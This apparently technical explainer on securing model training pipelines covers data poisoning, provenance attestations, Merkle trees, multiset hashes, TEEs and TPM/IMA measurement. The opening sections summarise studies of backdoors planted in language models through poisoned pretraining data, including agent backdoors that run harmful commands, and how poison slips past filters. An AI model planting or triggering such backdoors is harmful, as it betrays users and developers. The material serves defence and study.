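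Later work suggests that 250 poisoned documents are not enough for every backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the 2025 study, tested a more complicated backdoor that makes an AI agent run a harmful command. Its models also went through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which the 2025 study had not tested. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of test prompts, compared with 20% when poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. These results come from single runs.

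General damage to a model, by contrast, depends on the poisoned share of the data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that models became worse at predicting clean text by approximately C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and its training. Adding clean data therefore reduces this kind of damage. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples to poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen a hidden behaviour. The effect depended on the kind of clean data and disappeared when the clean examples were all general instructions.

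### How poison gets through the filters

Developers who train on web pages use automatic filters to remove poor text and code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested such filters on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately wrong text and code to the programs that collect training data. Three people examined a sample and found defects in 66.5% of the code. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. In one example, the code did the opposite of what it should in each of two cases, but it was valid, so a filter that examines format would not detect the error.

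Asking a language model to judge the content did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same criteria as the human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the reviewers was between 0.16 and 0.57, while the reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations on stored copies of web pages to estimate how often text planted in website comments would reach a training set.

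| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when a program extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

The filters removed most pages with planted text, but they also removed all but 7.2% of pages with natural comments, so they reduced the amount of planted text without distinguishing it from ordinary text. Getting past the filters also did not guarantee a lasting effect. The planted text made models prefer one brand to another, but in the largest model, later training on clean data cut the shift from 19 percentage points to under three.

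Filters for poisoned data have had mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary material on the same subject. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, looks for patterns that many poisoned examples share. It suppressed various attacks in 19 test configurations but also removed good data from clean collections.

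Because new data is hard to judge from its content, it helps to know where it came from. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of the same page from different crawls to find newly added comments. The company could similarly record which account submitted each ticket and limit how many from each account enter the training data.

### Signing the result of the check

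Once the August tickets have passed, their digest can serve as the expected value for every later stage. Those stages also need evidence that the check took place. A log line that reads "passed" is not enough because it does not identify the data, the rules or the person who accepted an alarm. The company can record these details in a signed in-toto statement. The one shown here covers the August with the strike, with the envelope omitted and the digests shortened.

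```
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "tickets-raw-2026-08", "digest": {"sha256": "5d0e"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "content check v1",
  "predicate": {
    "checker":   {"name": "check.py", "digest": {"sha256": "3ae6"}},
    "schema":    {"name": "tickets-schema", "digest": {"sha256": "b71c"}},
    "baseline":  {"name": "statistics-2026-07", "digest": {"sha256": "2f98"}},
    "threshold": 0.05,
    "distance":  0.138,
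    "result":    "accepted by exception",
    "reason":    "strike at delivery firm",
    "approver":  "data-team-key-2"
  }
}
```

Without a digest of the baseline, someone could compare the batch with its own statistics and get a distance of zero. They could also remove a rule from the schema just before the check and restore it afterwards if the schema had no digest. TFDV stores its schemas, statistics and anomalies as data objects, so the company can save and hash them like any other artifact.

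The prepare stage then lists the digest of this signed result among its inputs, next to `tickets-raw` and `clean.py`, which makes the result part of the chain of stage records. Before fine-tuning, the gate can confirm that the result covers the same tickets the prepare stage read, that the schema is the one in the current policy, and that a permitted key signed both the result and any exception. A separate service should run the check and sign the result, so that the prepare stage does not validate its own input. Proving that this service used the actual tickets to compute the distance requires attested statistics, which the next section covers.

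The company can also recheck its stored batches when somebody discovers a new kind of fault. Suppose it learns in November that an intruder added 300 tickets to the support system in August and that the check missed them. It can add a rule for such tickets, run the new check on the stored batches, and use the stage records to retrain only the models that used an affected batch.

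## Hashing datasets and weights too large to load at once

When the gate hashes `tickets-clean` at 01:55, the digest describes what the disk held at that time. The fine-tuning job starts five minutes later and keeps reading the file for more than seven hours. The hosting provider controls the disk throughout, so one of its administrators could do the following.

1. At 01:55 the gate hashes the file and gets the expected digest, 7be2.
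2. At 02:10 the administrator replaces 300 tickets on the disk.
3. At 02:20 the job reads the replaced tickets and trains on them.
4. At 09:00 the administrator puts the original tickets back.

If the company hashes the file again after the job ends, it still gets 7be2. Both checks pass and the stage record lists the approved digest, but the model was trained on tickets that nobody approved. This is the check-to-use gap, and hashing the file on disk more often narrows it without closing it.

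### Checking the copy that the job uses

The job can close the gap by running in a TEE and copying the whole file into protected memory. It hashes that copy, compares the digest with the expected value, and trains only from the copy. The administrator can still change the disk, but the job no longer reads it. If the job hashed the file on disk before copying it, the gap would remain open.

Loading a whole file before hashing it works only if the file fits in memory. The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, takes up more than 800 GB. The tests in *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used a protected virtual machine with 128 GB of memory. Programs usually handle large datasets by memory mapping, which lets a program treat a file as if it were in memory while the operating system fetches each part from disk as needed. Hugging Face's dataset library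 does this by default. At each fetch, whoever controls the disk has another chance to supply different data.

Weights are easier to protect than training data. A job normally reads all the weights once, at the start, and keeps them in memory, so it can hash them as they arrive. (A later section covers attacks on weights after loading.) Training data is harder to protect because the job reads it in small pieces, usually in random order so that the order of the file does not bias the model.

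For the comparison below, suppose the company adds transcripts of phone calls, and `tickets-clean` grows to 800 GB in 200 million records of about 4,000 bytes each. A single hash of the whole file is then of little use during training, because SHA-256 has to process every byte before it gives a digest. The job would have to read all 800 GB to check one record. Chantasantitam and colleagues raise this objection to Atlas, which hashes whole files.

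### Signed manifests and OpenSSF Model Signing

A signed manifest splits the hashing into smaller jobs by giving each file its own digest. CoSAI notes that several processors can then hash files at the same time, and suggests separate digests for portions of extremely large files.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for such manifests. One signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. The publisher can sign with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore's short-lived keys. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a program that implements the format, first checks the signature and then compares the signed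 digests with new ones computed from the files on disk. Each digest may cover a whole file or a shard, which is a piece of a file. By default, the program ignores Git version-control files, so the signature does not cover them.

Sigstore published timings for an early version, each from a single run. On a machine with 48 virtual processors, verifying the 14 GB language model Falcon-7B took 11.8 seconds with one method and 1.8 seconds with another that hashed 1 GB shards in parallel. On a machine with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory, both methods took about two minutes. The small machine could not hold the model in memory, so disk speed was probably the limit. At the same rates, 800 GB would take between about two minutes and two hours.

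The program checks files on disk before another program loads them, so someone can change the files in between. Google (2025) recommends verifying a model before using it at any step, including when someone uploads it to a hub or selects it for deployment. More frequent checks catch more accidents and careless intruders, but they do not stop an administrator from changing the files after the last check. To prevent that, the loading program has to copy each shard into protected memory, hash it there and use that copy.

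Checking a whole shard at a time is practical for weights but not for data read in random order, because the job would have to read a 1 GB shard to check one 4,000-byte record. Support for datasets is also newer than support for models. Sigstore's announcement of version 1.0, *Taming the Wild West of ML*, left dataset support to future work, and *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) described extending the manifest to datasets.

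### Merkle trees over data blocks

A Merkle tree lets the job check one record at a time. It has the same structure as the tree behind a transparency log, with a record in place of each log entry. Somebody builds the tree once from the approved data, and its root becomes the expected value.

1. The job keeps the root in protected memory. The data and the rest of the tree can stay on the untrusted disk.
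2. To read a record, the job copies the record into protected memory, along with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree.
3. It calculates a root from the record and those hashes, as in a log's inclusion proof.
4. If the result equals the root in protected memory, the job uses the record. Otherwise it stops, before the record reaches the model.

If an administrator changes both a record and the hashes on the disk, the check still fails because the false hashes lead to the wrong root. The check also detects swapped records, since each record has a fixed place in the tree. With 200 million records, the tree has 28 levels, so each read needs 28 extra hashes, or 896 bytes.

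The company could reduce that work by using more memory. The digests of all 200 million records take up 6.4 GB, which fits easily in 128 GB. The job could load the list, check it against the root once, and then verify each record with a single hash.

### Incremental multiset hashes

*Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking* (Clarke, Devadas and colleagues, 2003) introduced hash functions for multisets, which are collections where order does not matter and items can repeat. The job keeps one running hash and updates it each time it reads a record. The final hash is the same for every reading order, so the job can compare it with a hash of the approved data.

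In one of their constructions, the hash of a multiset M is a product:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^M(b)

Here b is an item, h(b) is its ordinary hash treated as a number, and M(b) is the number of times b appears. When q is prime, all multiplication is modulo q, so each step keeps only the remainder after dividing by q.

This toy example would be insecure in practice. Suppose q is 101 and the dataset has three records, whose hashes are 17, 45 and 62. One job reads them in the order 1, 2, 3 and another in the order 3, 1, 2. The arrow stands for taking the remainder after dividing by q.

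| Read | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 17 | 62 |
| Second | 17 × 45 = 765 → 58 | 62 × 17 = 1,054 → 44 |
| Third | 58 × 62 = 3,596 → 61 | 44 × 45 = 1,980 → 61 |

Both jobs end with 61. If an administrator alters record 2 so that its hash becomes 30, the total is 7 and the comparison fails.

With such a small prime, there are only 100 possible totals. An attacker could add spaces to a false ticket until its hash was 45, which would take about 100 attempts. An attacker can also change several records and look for a combination with the right product. Clarke and colleagues prove that, if h behaves like a random function, finding two collections with the same total is as hard as the discrete logarithm problem (finding x given only g and g^x). Nobody knows a practical way to solve this problem for a suitably chosen 2,048-bit prime. Their construction needs no secret key,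 so an outsider can recompute the total.

Clarke and colleagues designed these functions for a processor that stores its data in untrusted memory chips. The processor keeps one total for everything it writes and another for everything it reads, and compares the two at the end. Time stamps allow it to detect old values. In *Hardware Mechanisms for Memory Integrity Checking*, Suh, Clarke and colleagues developed hardware that verifies a sequence of memory operations in the same way.

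The next table applies the four methods to the 800 GB dataset.

| Method | Expected value | What the job reads to check one record | When a change comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash of the whole file | 32 bytes | All 800 GB | Before use, but only if the whole file fits in protected memory |
| Signed manifest with 1 GB shards | 800 digests, or about 26 KB | 1 GB | Before use, if the job uses the copy it hashed |
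| Merkle tree | 32 bytes | The record and 28 hashes | Before use |
| Multiset hash | 256 bytes | It cannot check one record | At the end, when the job or a verifier compares totals |

Late detection may be acceptable in training, because nobody uses `tuned-model` until the job has finished. The company can hold the model back until the totals match, and loses only the GPU time if they don't. Late detection is riskier if a record can do harm as soon as the job opens it. For example, a record that exploited a bug in the loading software could take over the job and make it report a false total.

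### From Laminator to PAL\*M

PAL\*M applies a multiset hash to machine learning. Its predecessor, *Laminator* (Duddu, Gunn and Asokan, 2024), produces verifiable "property cards", which are signed statements about a model or dataset, such as how the model was trained. The computation runs inside a TEE, which measures the inputs and outputs and signs the result. A verifier receives these attestations and the chip maker's certificates together in an "assertion bundle". The prototype used Intel's SGX, and according to Chantasantitam and colleagues it handled only classifiers running on CPUs, with all the data inside the TEE. Large language models need GPUs, and their datasets are often too large to fit inside the TEE.

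PAL\*M therefore runs the job in a confidential virtual machine connected to a GPU with its own TEE. It measures data in one of two ways.

- If the dataset fits in protected memory, PAL\*M loads it, hashes it once with an ordinary hash function and uses that copy throughout.
- If the dataset is memory-mapped, PAL\*M hashes each record when the job reads it and multiplies the result into a running total.

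The prototype uses SHA-256 and a 2,048-bit prime. It hashes each record together with its index, the position at which the job asked for it. If PAL\*M hashed only the text, an administrator could swap records 5 and 9 without changing the total. With the index included, a job that asks for record 5 and receives record 9 hashes record 9's text with index 5, a pair that is not in the approved dataset, so the total is wrong.

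Chantasantitam and colleagues prove that this protection is as strong as the multiset hash. If the job requests each index once, receives a wrong record, and still gets the right total, the attacker has found two different collections with the same hash. The proof does not cover an attacker who breaks the TEE, and they exclude side channels and physical attacks on the hardware.

At the end of the job, the hardware signs a quote (covered in a later section) containing the measurements. For fine-tuning, the measurements include digests of the original model, the tokenizer, the settings, the dataset and the new model. The company can give the quote to a customer without revealing its tickets or weights.

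PAL\*M can also attest statistics, which fills a gap in the content check on new tickets. The program that calculates each category's share runs in the TEE. The quote ties the digest of the statistics to the digest of the tickets, so the data team can no longer attach shares calculated from a cleaner batch to this one. A verifier still has to confirm that the program in the TEE is the approved one.

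The verifier may have only an ordinary digest of a dataset, because that is what most publishers provide. PAL\*M can compute both the ordinary digest and the multiset hash in the TEE and attest that both come from the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. The full collection would take more than nine hours at that rate, but the company would have to do it only once for each version of a dataset.

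### What PAL\*M costs

The prototype ran on a server with an Intel Xeon processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU with 94 GB of memory, and used Intel TDX for the confidential virtual machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on BookCorpus. They also fine-tuned and tested three larger models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini. The fine-tuning data was a cleaned version of Alpaca, with about 52,000 instructions and answers.

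The table gives the overhead as a share of total running time, averaged over five runs. Ranges cover the three larger models.

| Operation | Data in memory | Memory-mapped data |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.014% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.10% to 0.19% | 1.4% to 2.3% |
| Evaluation on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | 0.9% to 2.5% | 7.7% to 11.2% |
| Evaluation on German–English translation | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
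| Preparing a hundredth of BookCorpus | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Computing statistics on BookCorpus | 0.02% | 42.5% |

Hashing a record took between 2.3 and 2.6 milliseconds in every memory-mapped test, so the relative overhead depends mostly on how much other work the job does with each record. Fine-tuning took 197 to 376 milliseconds per record, so the hashing was almost unnoticeable. Preparing data took only about four milliseconds per record, so the relative overhead was much larger.

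Three operations did not use a large dataset. Quantizing Llama had an overhead of 4.8%. In a chat session of 50 questions, the overhead was between 3.8% and 11.4%, but for a single question it was between 46% and 66%. Most of this overhead came from hashing the weights, which took about 27 seconds for Llama whether the model answered one question or fifty. A service that hashes its weights once and then answers thousands of customers would have a much lower overhead per customer.

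Chantasantitam and colleagues summarise the overhead as under 11% for common operations, but two of their Llama results are slightly higher, at 11.2% for MMLU and 11.4% for the chat session. Overhead expressed as a share of total time also looks smaller than the delay a user would notice. Computing statistics on memory-mapped data took 577 minutes instead of 332, which is 74% longer. The baseline already ran under TDX, so none of these figures include the overhead of the TEE itself.

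The tests also included no dataset too large to fit in memory. Even the full BookCorpus took up only 5.5 GB of the 128 GB available when loaded. At 2.4 milliseconds per record, the company's 200 million records would need about 133 hours of processor time, or a little over four hours if split perfectly across 32 processors. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree for jobs that read only part of a dataset, but did not time one. For a company with memory to spare, a list of record digests might take less computation and would let it detect a bad record before using it.

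A different multiset hash could also be faster. In a test, a version using elliptic curves, which allow smaller numbers for the same security, cut the time spent on hashing by 47%. That version is suitable only for public data because its timing depends on the content of each record. The company's tickets are private, so it would need another version whose timing doesn't leak their content.

### Reading order and repeated epochs

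A multiset hash does not record the order in which the job read the data. Order affects what a model learns, so two jobs with the same hash can produce different models. In PAL\*M, the program that picks the order runs inside the TEE, so the hosting provider can't choose it. Whoever submits the job still can, for example by trying several random seeds and keeping the model they like best. If the order matters, the company should put the seed in `train.yaml`, because the quote includes the digest of the settings. Someone with the same software could then reproduce the order.

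Many jobs make several full passes, or epochs, through the data. Chantasantitam and colleagues require the job to read every record exactly once and do not work through the case of several epochs. In their fine-tuning test, PAL\*M measured about 51,800 records, which matches a single pass through Alpaca. The exponent in the formula covers repeats. If T is the total for one epoch, the total after E epochs should be T^E modulo q. In the toy example, two epochs give 61 × 61 = 3,721, which reduces to 85. A scheme that combined hashes with XOR would give zero after two epochs whatever the records were, because any number XORed with itself is zero.

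A single total for both epochs can fail to expose an uneven schedule. If the job reads record 1 twice in the first epoch and record 2 twice in the second, the total is still 85. Starting a new total for each epoch and comparing it with T is safer. It also reveals tampering after one epoch, before the company has paid for the rest.

Some training programs have an option to drop the last few records of an epoch if there are too few to fill a batch. The total then fails to match even though nobody has tampered with anything, so the company has to turn this option off or use a Merkle tree.

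When tampering does cause a mismatch, the total doesn't show which record was wrong. The company can compare the disk with a clean copy, but it will find no difference if an administrator has already restored the original tickets. The company would then know that the job had read false data but not which data, and would have to discard the model.

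## Recording the computing environment

Even when the fine-tuning job reads exactly the approved tickets, the resulting model depends on the hardware and software that process them. Computers round most decimal numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A new version of a GPU library may add the same numbers in a different order, and over thousands of training steps the differences can grow until two runs end with different weights. The hosting provider could also change the software deliberately. An environment trace records the hardware and software the job ran on, so the company can look for both kinds of change.

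### What an environment trace should hold

| Item | How it can change the result | How it can help to hide tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and GPU firmware (software built into the hardware) | An update may disable an instruction, so a library calculates another way | It runs before any program that could check it |
| Kernel | It controls which processor features programs can use | It can hide files and processes from every other program |
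| Drivers | The GPU driver may translate the same code differently | All data for the GPU passes through the driver |
| Container image | It sets the versions of Python and the other tools | It may contain an altered copy of Python |
| Libraries | A new version may change a default setting | An altered library can change tickets after the job has hashed them |
| Command line | It selects the settings file | An option may turn a check off |
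| Environment variables (named settings that a program gets at its start) | `PYTHONHASHSEED` can affect the order in which Python goes through a set | `LD_PRELOAD` can insert another library |
| Random seeds | They determine the order of the data | Someone can try many seeds and keep a favourite result |
| Numerical settings | NVIDIA's TF32 format keeps 10 bits of a number's fraction instead of 23 | A provider can save money by calculating less precisely than agreed |
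| Network access | The job may download a newer file during the run | The job may fetch code that nobody has hashed |

Hashing files is not enough, because an environment variable such as `LD_PRELOAD` can change which code a program runs. On Linux, this variable makes a program use a chosen library before the standard ones. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheating in computer games, uses it to intercept a game's network connections without changing the game. An intruder could use it to replace the function that reads files, and `train.py` and its usual libraries would still match their approved digests. *Technical Report* (2019), which describes a toolkit for finding malicious code in running programs, observes that existing measurement tools concentrated on boot software, the kernel and files. It extends measurement to environment variables and how programs load their libraries.

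A program could collect most of the items in the table by querying the operating system, but a compromised kernel can return any answer, including the version number of a clean kernel. The trace therefore needs measurements taken before the kernel started.

### How a register accumulates measurements

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a secure component, often a separate chip, with 24 registers for measurements. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which means combining a new digest with the value already there:

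new = H(old || digest)

The symbol || means joining two values end to end. Suppose a register starts at zero and receives three digests: a for the boot loader (the program that loads the kernel), b for the kernel and c for a container image.

```
Start                r0 = 0
Extend with a        r1 = H(r0 || a)
Extend with b        r2 = H(r1 || b)
Extend with c        r3 = H(r2 || c)
```

If c came before b, the last two steps would give H(H(r1 || c) || b), which differs from r3. A register thus preserves order, unlike a multiset hash.

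Suppose that b is the digest of a malicious kernel, and that this kernel tries to make the register look as though the approved kernel, with digest b′, had started. The register would have to hold H(r1 || b′), but it already holds r2. Since the malicious kernel can only add digests to the register, it would have to find an x for which H(r2 || x) = H(r1 || b′). This is infeasible because it requires finding two such inputs with the same hash.

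The register returns to zero when the machine restarts, and the firmware then starts measuring again. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) cites attacks that reset some TPM chips while the machine keeps running and then fill them with the measurements of a clean system.

### From firmware to the training script

In measured boot, each program hashes the next one and extends a register with the hash before handing over control. A malicious boot loader cannot prevent its own hash from being recorded, because the firmware records it before the boot loader runs. Measured boot leaves this evidence for a verifier but does not stop the malicious program from running.

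Intel TDX gives each confidential virtual machine five registers. MRTD holds the measurement of the machine's initial contents. The other four, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3], are run-time measurement registers. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), they start at zero and follow the rule above with SHA-384, a hash function with longer digests. The next table follows the layout in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* and adds the last row's contents for the company's job.

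| Register | What goes in | Who measures it | Nearest TPM registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRTD | The virtual firmware | The TDX module, while it builds the virtual machine | 0 |
| RTMR[0] | Firmware settings | The firmware | 1 and 7 |
| RTMR[1] | The boot loader | The firmware | 4 |
| RTMR[2] | The kernel and its command line | The boot loader | 8 and 9 |
| RTMR[3] | The container image, `train.py` and its command | A start-up program that the company supplies | None |

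Other systems divide the contents differently. *Intel TDX Demystified* describes firmware that puts the kernel in RTMR[1], so a verifier has to know which layout a machine uses. Dividing the work can also leave some contents unmeasured. When a machine starts the kernel without a boot loader, the kernel's own start-up code has to measure the command line and the initial file system. The Launchpad bug report *TDX* is a request for this missing support.

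The chain from the kernel to the container needs particular care because measuring the kernel does not cover the programs on the disk, including the start-up program that will measure `train.py`. One remedy is dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block against a Merkle tree as the machine reads it. The company puts the root of the tree on the kernel's command line. RTMR[2] then covers the root, and through it every file on that disk.

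The start-up program hashes the container image, the script and the command, and extends RTMR[3] with each digest before it launches the job. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), Linux has let programs extend the register since version 6.16 by writing 48 bytes, the length of a SHA-384 digest, to a special file. A job with permission to write to that file can add false entries but can't remove the true ones from the register.

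None of these registers covers the GPU's firmware. The GPU produces its own report, which the next section covers.

### Replaying the event log

Nobody can work out what went into a register from the one number it holds, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists every entry in order. The log for RTMR[3] might look like this, with shortened digests:

```
1   container image                                52ac
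2   train.py                                       a833
3   command: python train.py --config train.yaml   d90b
4   environment variables: 14 names and values     6e17
```

The verifier starts at zero, applies the extension rule to the four digests and compares the result with the register. If someone has changed, removed or reordered an entry, the values differ, so the log needs no protection. *TPM Event Log*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns against trusting the log without the registers. The verifier must also hash the command and the variables as written and compare the results with d90b and 6e17, because the extension rule covers only the digests, not the text beside them. Finally, it compares each digest with the company's policy.

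Real logs can be hard to find and interpret. Lacko and Švenda placed a recorder between a virtual machine and a simulated TPM to capture every command. They tested versions of systemd, the program that starts most Linux services, released between 2020 and 2025, and booted Linux 1,000 times with each version. The recordings matched the logs, but the log entries were spread across three files. On some systems, a verifier that requested only the main log could not recompute registers 10, 11 and 15, so it would reject a healthy machine if it rejected any machine it could not fully verify.

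They also found that systemd's boot loader had been measuring the kernel's command line into register 8 since 2016, but its documentation did not mention this until 2021. During those years, a verifier would have found an entry that the documentation did not explain.

Replaying the log cannot reveal a component that nobody measured, because such a component changes neither the register nor the log, so the two still agree. Lacko and Švenda acknowledge that their recorder has the same limit.

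### Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture

Boot measurements stop once the system is running, but the fine-tuning job then loads Python, a GPU driver and hundreds of library files. The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the record by measuring files as they are loaded.

1. A program runs a file, loads it as a library or opens it for reading.
2. The kernel checks whether IMA's policy has a rule for this kind of access.
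3. If so, it hashes the file's contents.
4. It adds the digest and file name to IMA's log, and extends register 10 of the TPM.

The first entry in the log is a hash of the boot registers, which ties the log to a particular boot. IMA can also compare a file with a stored hash or signature and refuse access if they don't match, according to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation.

What IMA records depends heavily on its policy. The built-in `tcb` policy, described in *IMA Policy* in the IMA documentation, covers every program that runs, every library, every kernel module and all files that the administrator account (root) opens for reading. The kernel treats `train.py` as a file that Python reads, not as a program. If the job runs under an ordinary account, as security guides recommend, this policy therefore records Python but not the script. If the job runs as root, the kernel has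 to hash all 800 GB of the enlarged `tickets-clean` when the job opens it. The company should write its own policy that includes the script and excludes the dataset, which the methods in the previous section handle better. The built-in policy also ignores files in tmpfs, a file system held in memory, so an intruder could run a program from there without IMA recording it.

IMA hashes a file when a program first accesses it, so it does not detect code that changes in memory later. It logs a violation if one program reads a file while another has it open for writing, because the digest may not match what the first program read. IMA also skips any file it has already recorded with the same contents, so the log can show that a library was loaded at some time since the machine started, but not that September's job loaded it. Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, raised this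 problem with the Linux developers, writing that IMA may not give the whole history of what ran. According to *PRA-TLS* (2026), Ruffin and colleagues found five weaknesses that attackers could use to evade IMA-based detection.

In two studies, IMA slowed single file operations much more than a complete job. *Analyzing the Overhead of Filesystem Protection Using Linux Security Modules* (Zhang, Jaeger and Liu, 2021) timed single operations on Linux 5.3. IMA and a companion module that protects file attributes slowed several of them, including reading and copying, by more than 50%, and changing a file's permissions by 135%. But such operations take only microseconds. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) timed a complete job, compiling the Linux kernel, with a policy that measured every file the job read, and found no noticeable slowdown. A training job is probably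 closer to the second test, if IMA doesn't measure the dataset. Both studies used kernels that are several years old.

### Other recorders

IMA records files, but the company also wants a record of commands, variables, seeds and network connections. The table compares methods that could provide it. The figures for `ptrace` and eBPF come from the file-tracing tests described earlier.

| Method | What it records | What it misses | Measured overhead | Can the job falsify it? |
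|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMA | Programs, libraries and selected files | Changes in memory, variables, network traffic | Over 50% on some file operations; not noticeable in a kernel compilation | Only by taking over the kernel, but it can avoid the policy's rules |
| `ptrace` | System calls of chosen processes, with their arguments | Calculations inside a process | About 16% of build time with a filter, about 100% without | Sometimes, by changing a file name in memory at the right moment |
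| eBPF monitor | Processes, files and connections across the whole machine | Calculations inside a process, and any events it loses | 7% to 13% of processor time | Yes, if it has administrator rights |
| Framework hooks | Seeds, numerical settings, scores and checkpoints | Everything outside the training process | No separate figure | Yes, because it runs in the same process |
| Separate recording container | Files and messages that enter or leave the job | Everything inside the job | No separate figure | It cannot edit the records, but it can supply false information |

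A system-call trace can capture the command and the environment variables because starting a program on Linux passes both to the kernel. A trace of network calls can show that the job contacted a server, but not what it received if the connection was encrypted. Lacko and Švenda point out that monitors inside the kernel, including eBPF, depend on the system being free of rootkits, malicious programs that use the kernel's powers to hide themselves. These monitors also cannot record events before the kernel started.

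Framework hooks are functions that training software calls at fixed points, such as the end of each epoch. They are the most direct way to record a setting like TF32, which a program can switch on during a run without making a system call. However, a malicious library could switch TF32 off just before the hook reads the setting and on again afterwards. Atlas uses hooks in two training frameworks together with a separate recording container. Spoczynski and colleagues report that the whole system added less than 8% to training time. They call the test preliminary and do not give separate figures for the hooks and the container.

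The methods complement each other, for example when an administrator opens a command shell on a running machine. Many companies use Kubernetes to start and manage containers on many machines. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) warns that a Kubernetes administrator can open a shell inside a running confidential virtual machine and act there as root. This does not change the boot registers, and IMA may add nothing either if the same shell program has already run once. An eBPF monitor would record the new process, but the administrator could then stop the monitor or edit its file. The record survives only if the monitor extends a register with the event before the shell can do anything.

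The company could record code from the measured disk image, processes and connections with an eBPF monitor, and seeds and numerical settings with a hook. The monitor should run outside the container, with privileges that the job lacks. The hook's entries are the least reliable, so the trace should label them as coming from the job itself.

### Large logs and secret values

According to IMA's documentation, one log entry takes about 300 bytes. A machine might have 5,000 entries after booting and reach 100,000 over time, which is 30 MB. A tracer that records every file access can produce far more. If a job opens a million small images in each of ten epochs, the log grows to 3 GB at 300 bytes per access. Log growth can also be a security weakness. IMA's `tcb` policy lets a malicious user add entries until the kernel runs out of memory, according to Gentoo Wiki's *Integrity Measurement Architecture*.

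Extending a TPM register for each event would be slow too. Instead, the monitor can write events to a file and extend the register once a minute with a digest of the new part. The September job ran for 7 hours and 40 minutes, so it would need 460 extensions. An intruder who took over the monitor at 05:30:40 could still rewrite the last 40 seconds of events, but not those from before 05:30. A verifier that checks the job while it runs needs only the entries added since its last check, plus the register value it calculated then.

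Environment variables often include passwords and access keys, so a trace that copied every variable would reveal these secrets to everyone who read it. Replacing each value with its hash protects a long random key, but not a short password, because a reader can hash likely passwords until one matches. Leaving out every variable that looks sensitive is also risky, because an intruder could keep a harmful setting out of the trace by giving it a sensitive-looking name.

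It is safer for the start-up program to clear the environment and set only the variables on an approved list. The trace can then show every name and value, and the job cannot inherit `LD_PRELOAD`. The job receives its secrets separately. In Schambach and colleagues' system, a kernel module hashes the machine learning application, and a separate service releases the decryption keys only if the hash matches the user's policy. An administrator who opens a shell in the same virtual machine does not receive the keys. Secrets also need to be kept out of the command line, where people sometimes type access keys.

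### Updates that change the expected values

Every update to the firmware, boot loader or kernel changes at least one digest, and a gate that checks for the old value will stop the job. *PRA-TLS* reports that Ruffin and colleagues saw unexpected operating system updates cause false alarms in this way. According to Intel's documentation, a new kernel is not measured until the machine restarts. Until then, the list of installed packages shows the new kernel while the old one is still running, so the trace should take the kernel's identity from the register and not from the list of packages.

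The company can avoid most updates during a job by switching off automatic installation. But if the job fails halfway and continues from a checkpoint on a new virtual machine, the second half may run in a slightly different environment, because Google Cloud boots each new machine with its latest virtual firmware. The company should then make a separate trace for each half and have the gate check both.

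Providers can reduce false alarms by measuring less. Google Cloud leaves the firmware's full binary out of register 0 of its virtual TPM so that routine changes do not break its customers' checks, but the register then no longer identifies the exact firmware. Register 7 identifies the keys that may sign boot software, so two kernels signed with the same key give the same value. A check of register 7 therefore still passes after a kernel update, but it also passes for an old kernel with a known security hole.

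Some operators update a machine with kexec, which starts a new kernel without restarting the hardware. The TPM registers then keep their old contents, so the verifier needs the logs from both kernels. The logs can still fail to match the registers, because IMA may lose entries made between loading the new kernel and starting it. A full restart before each long job avoids the problem.

### Reproducible images as a source of expected values

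The simplest way to get expected values is to start a machine that seems clean and copy its registers. This is trust on first use, so a malicious driver already on the machine would become part of the approved value.

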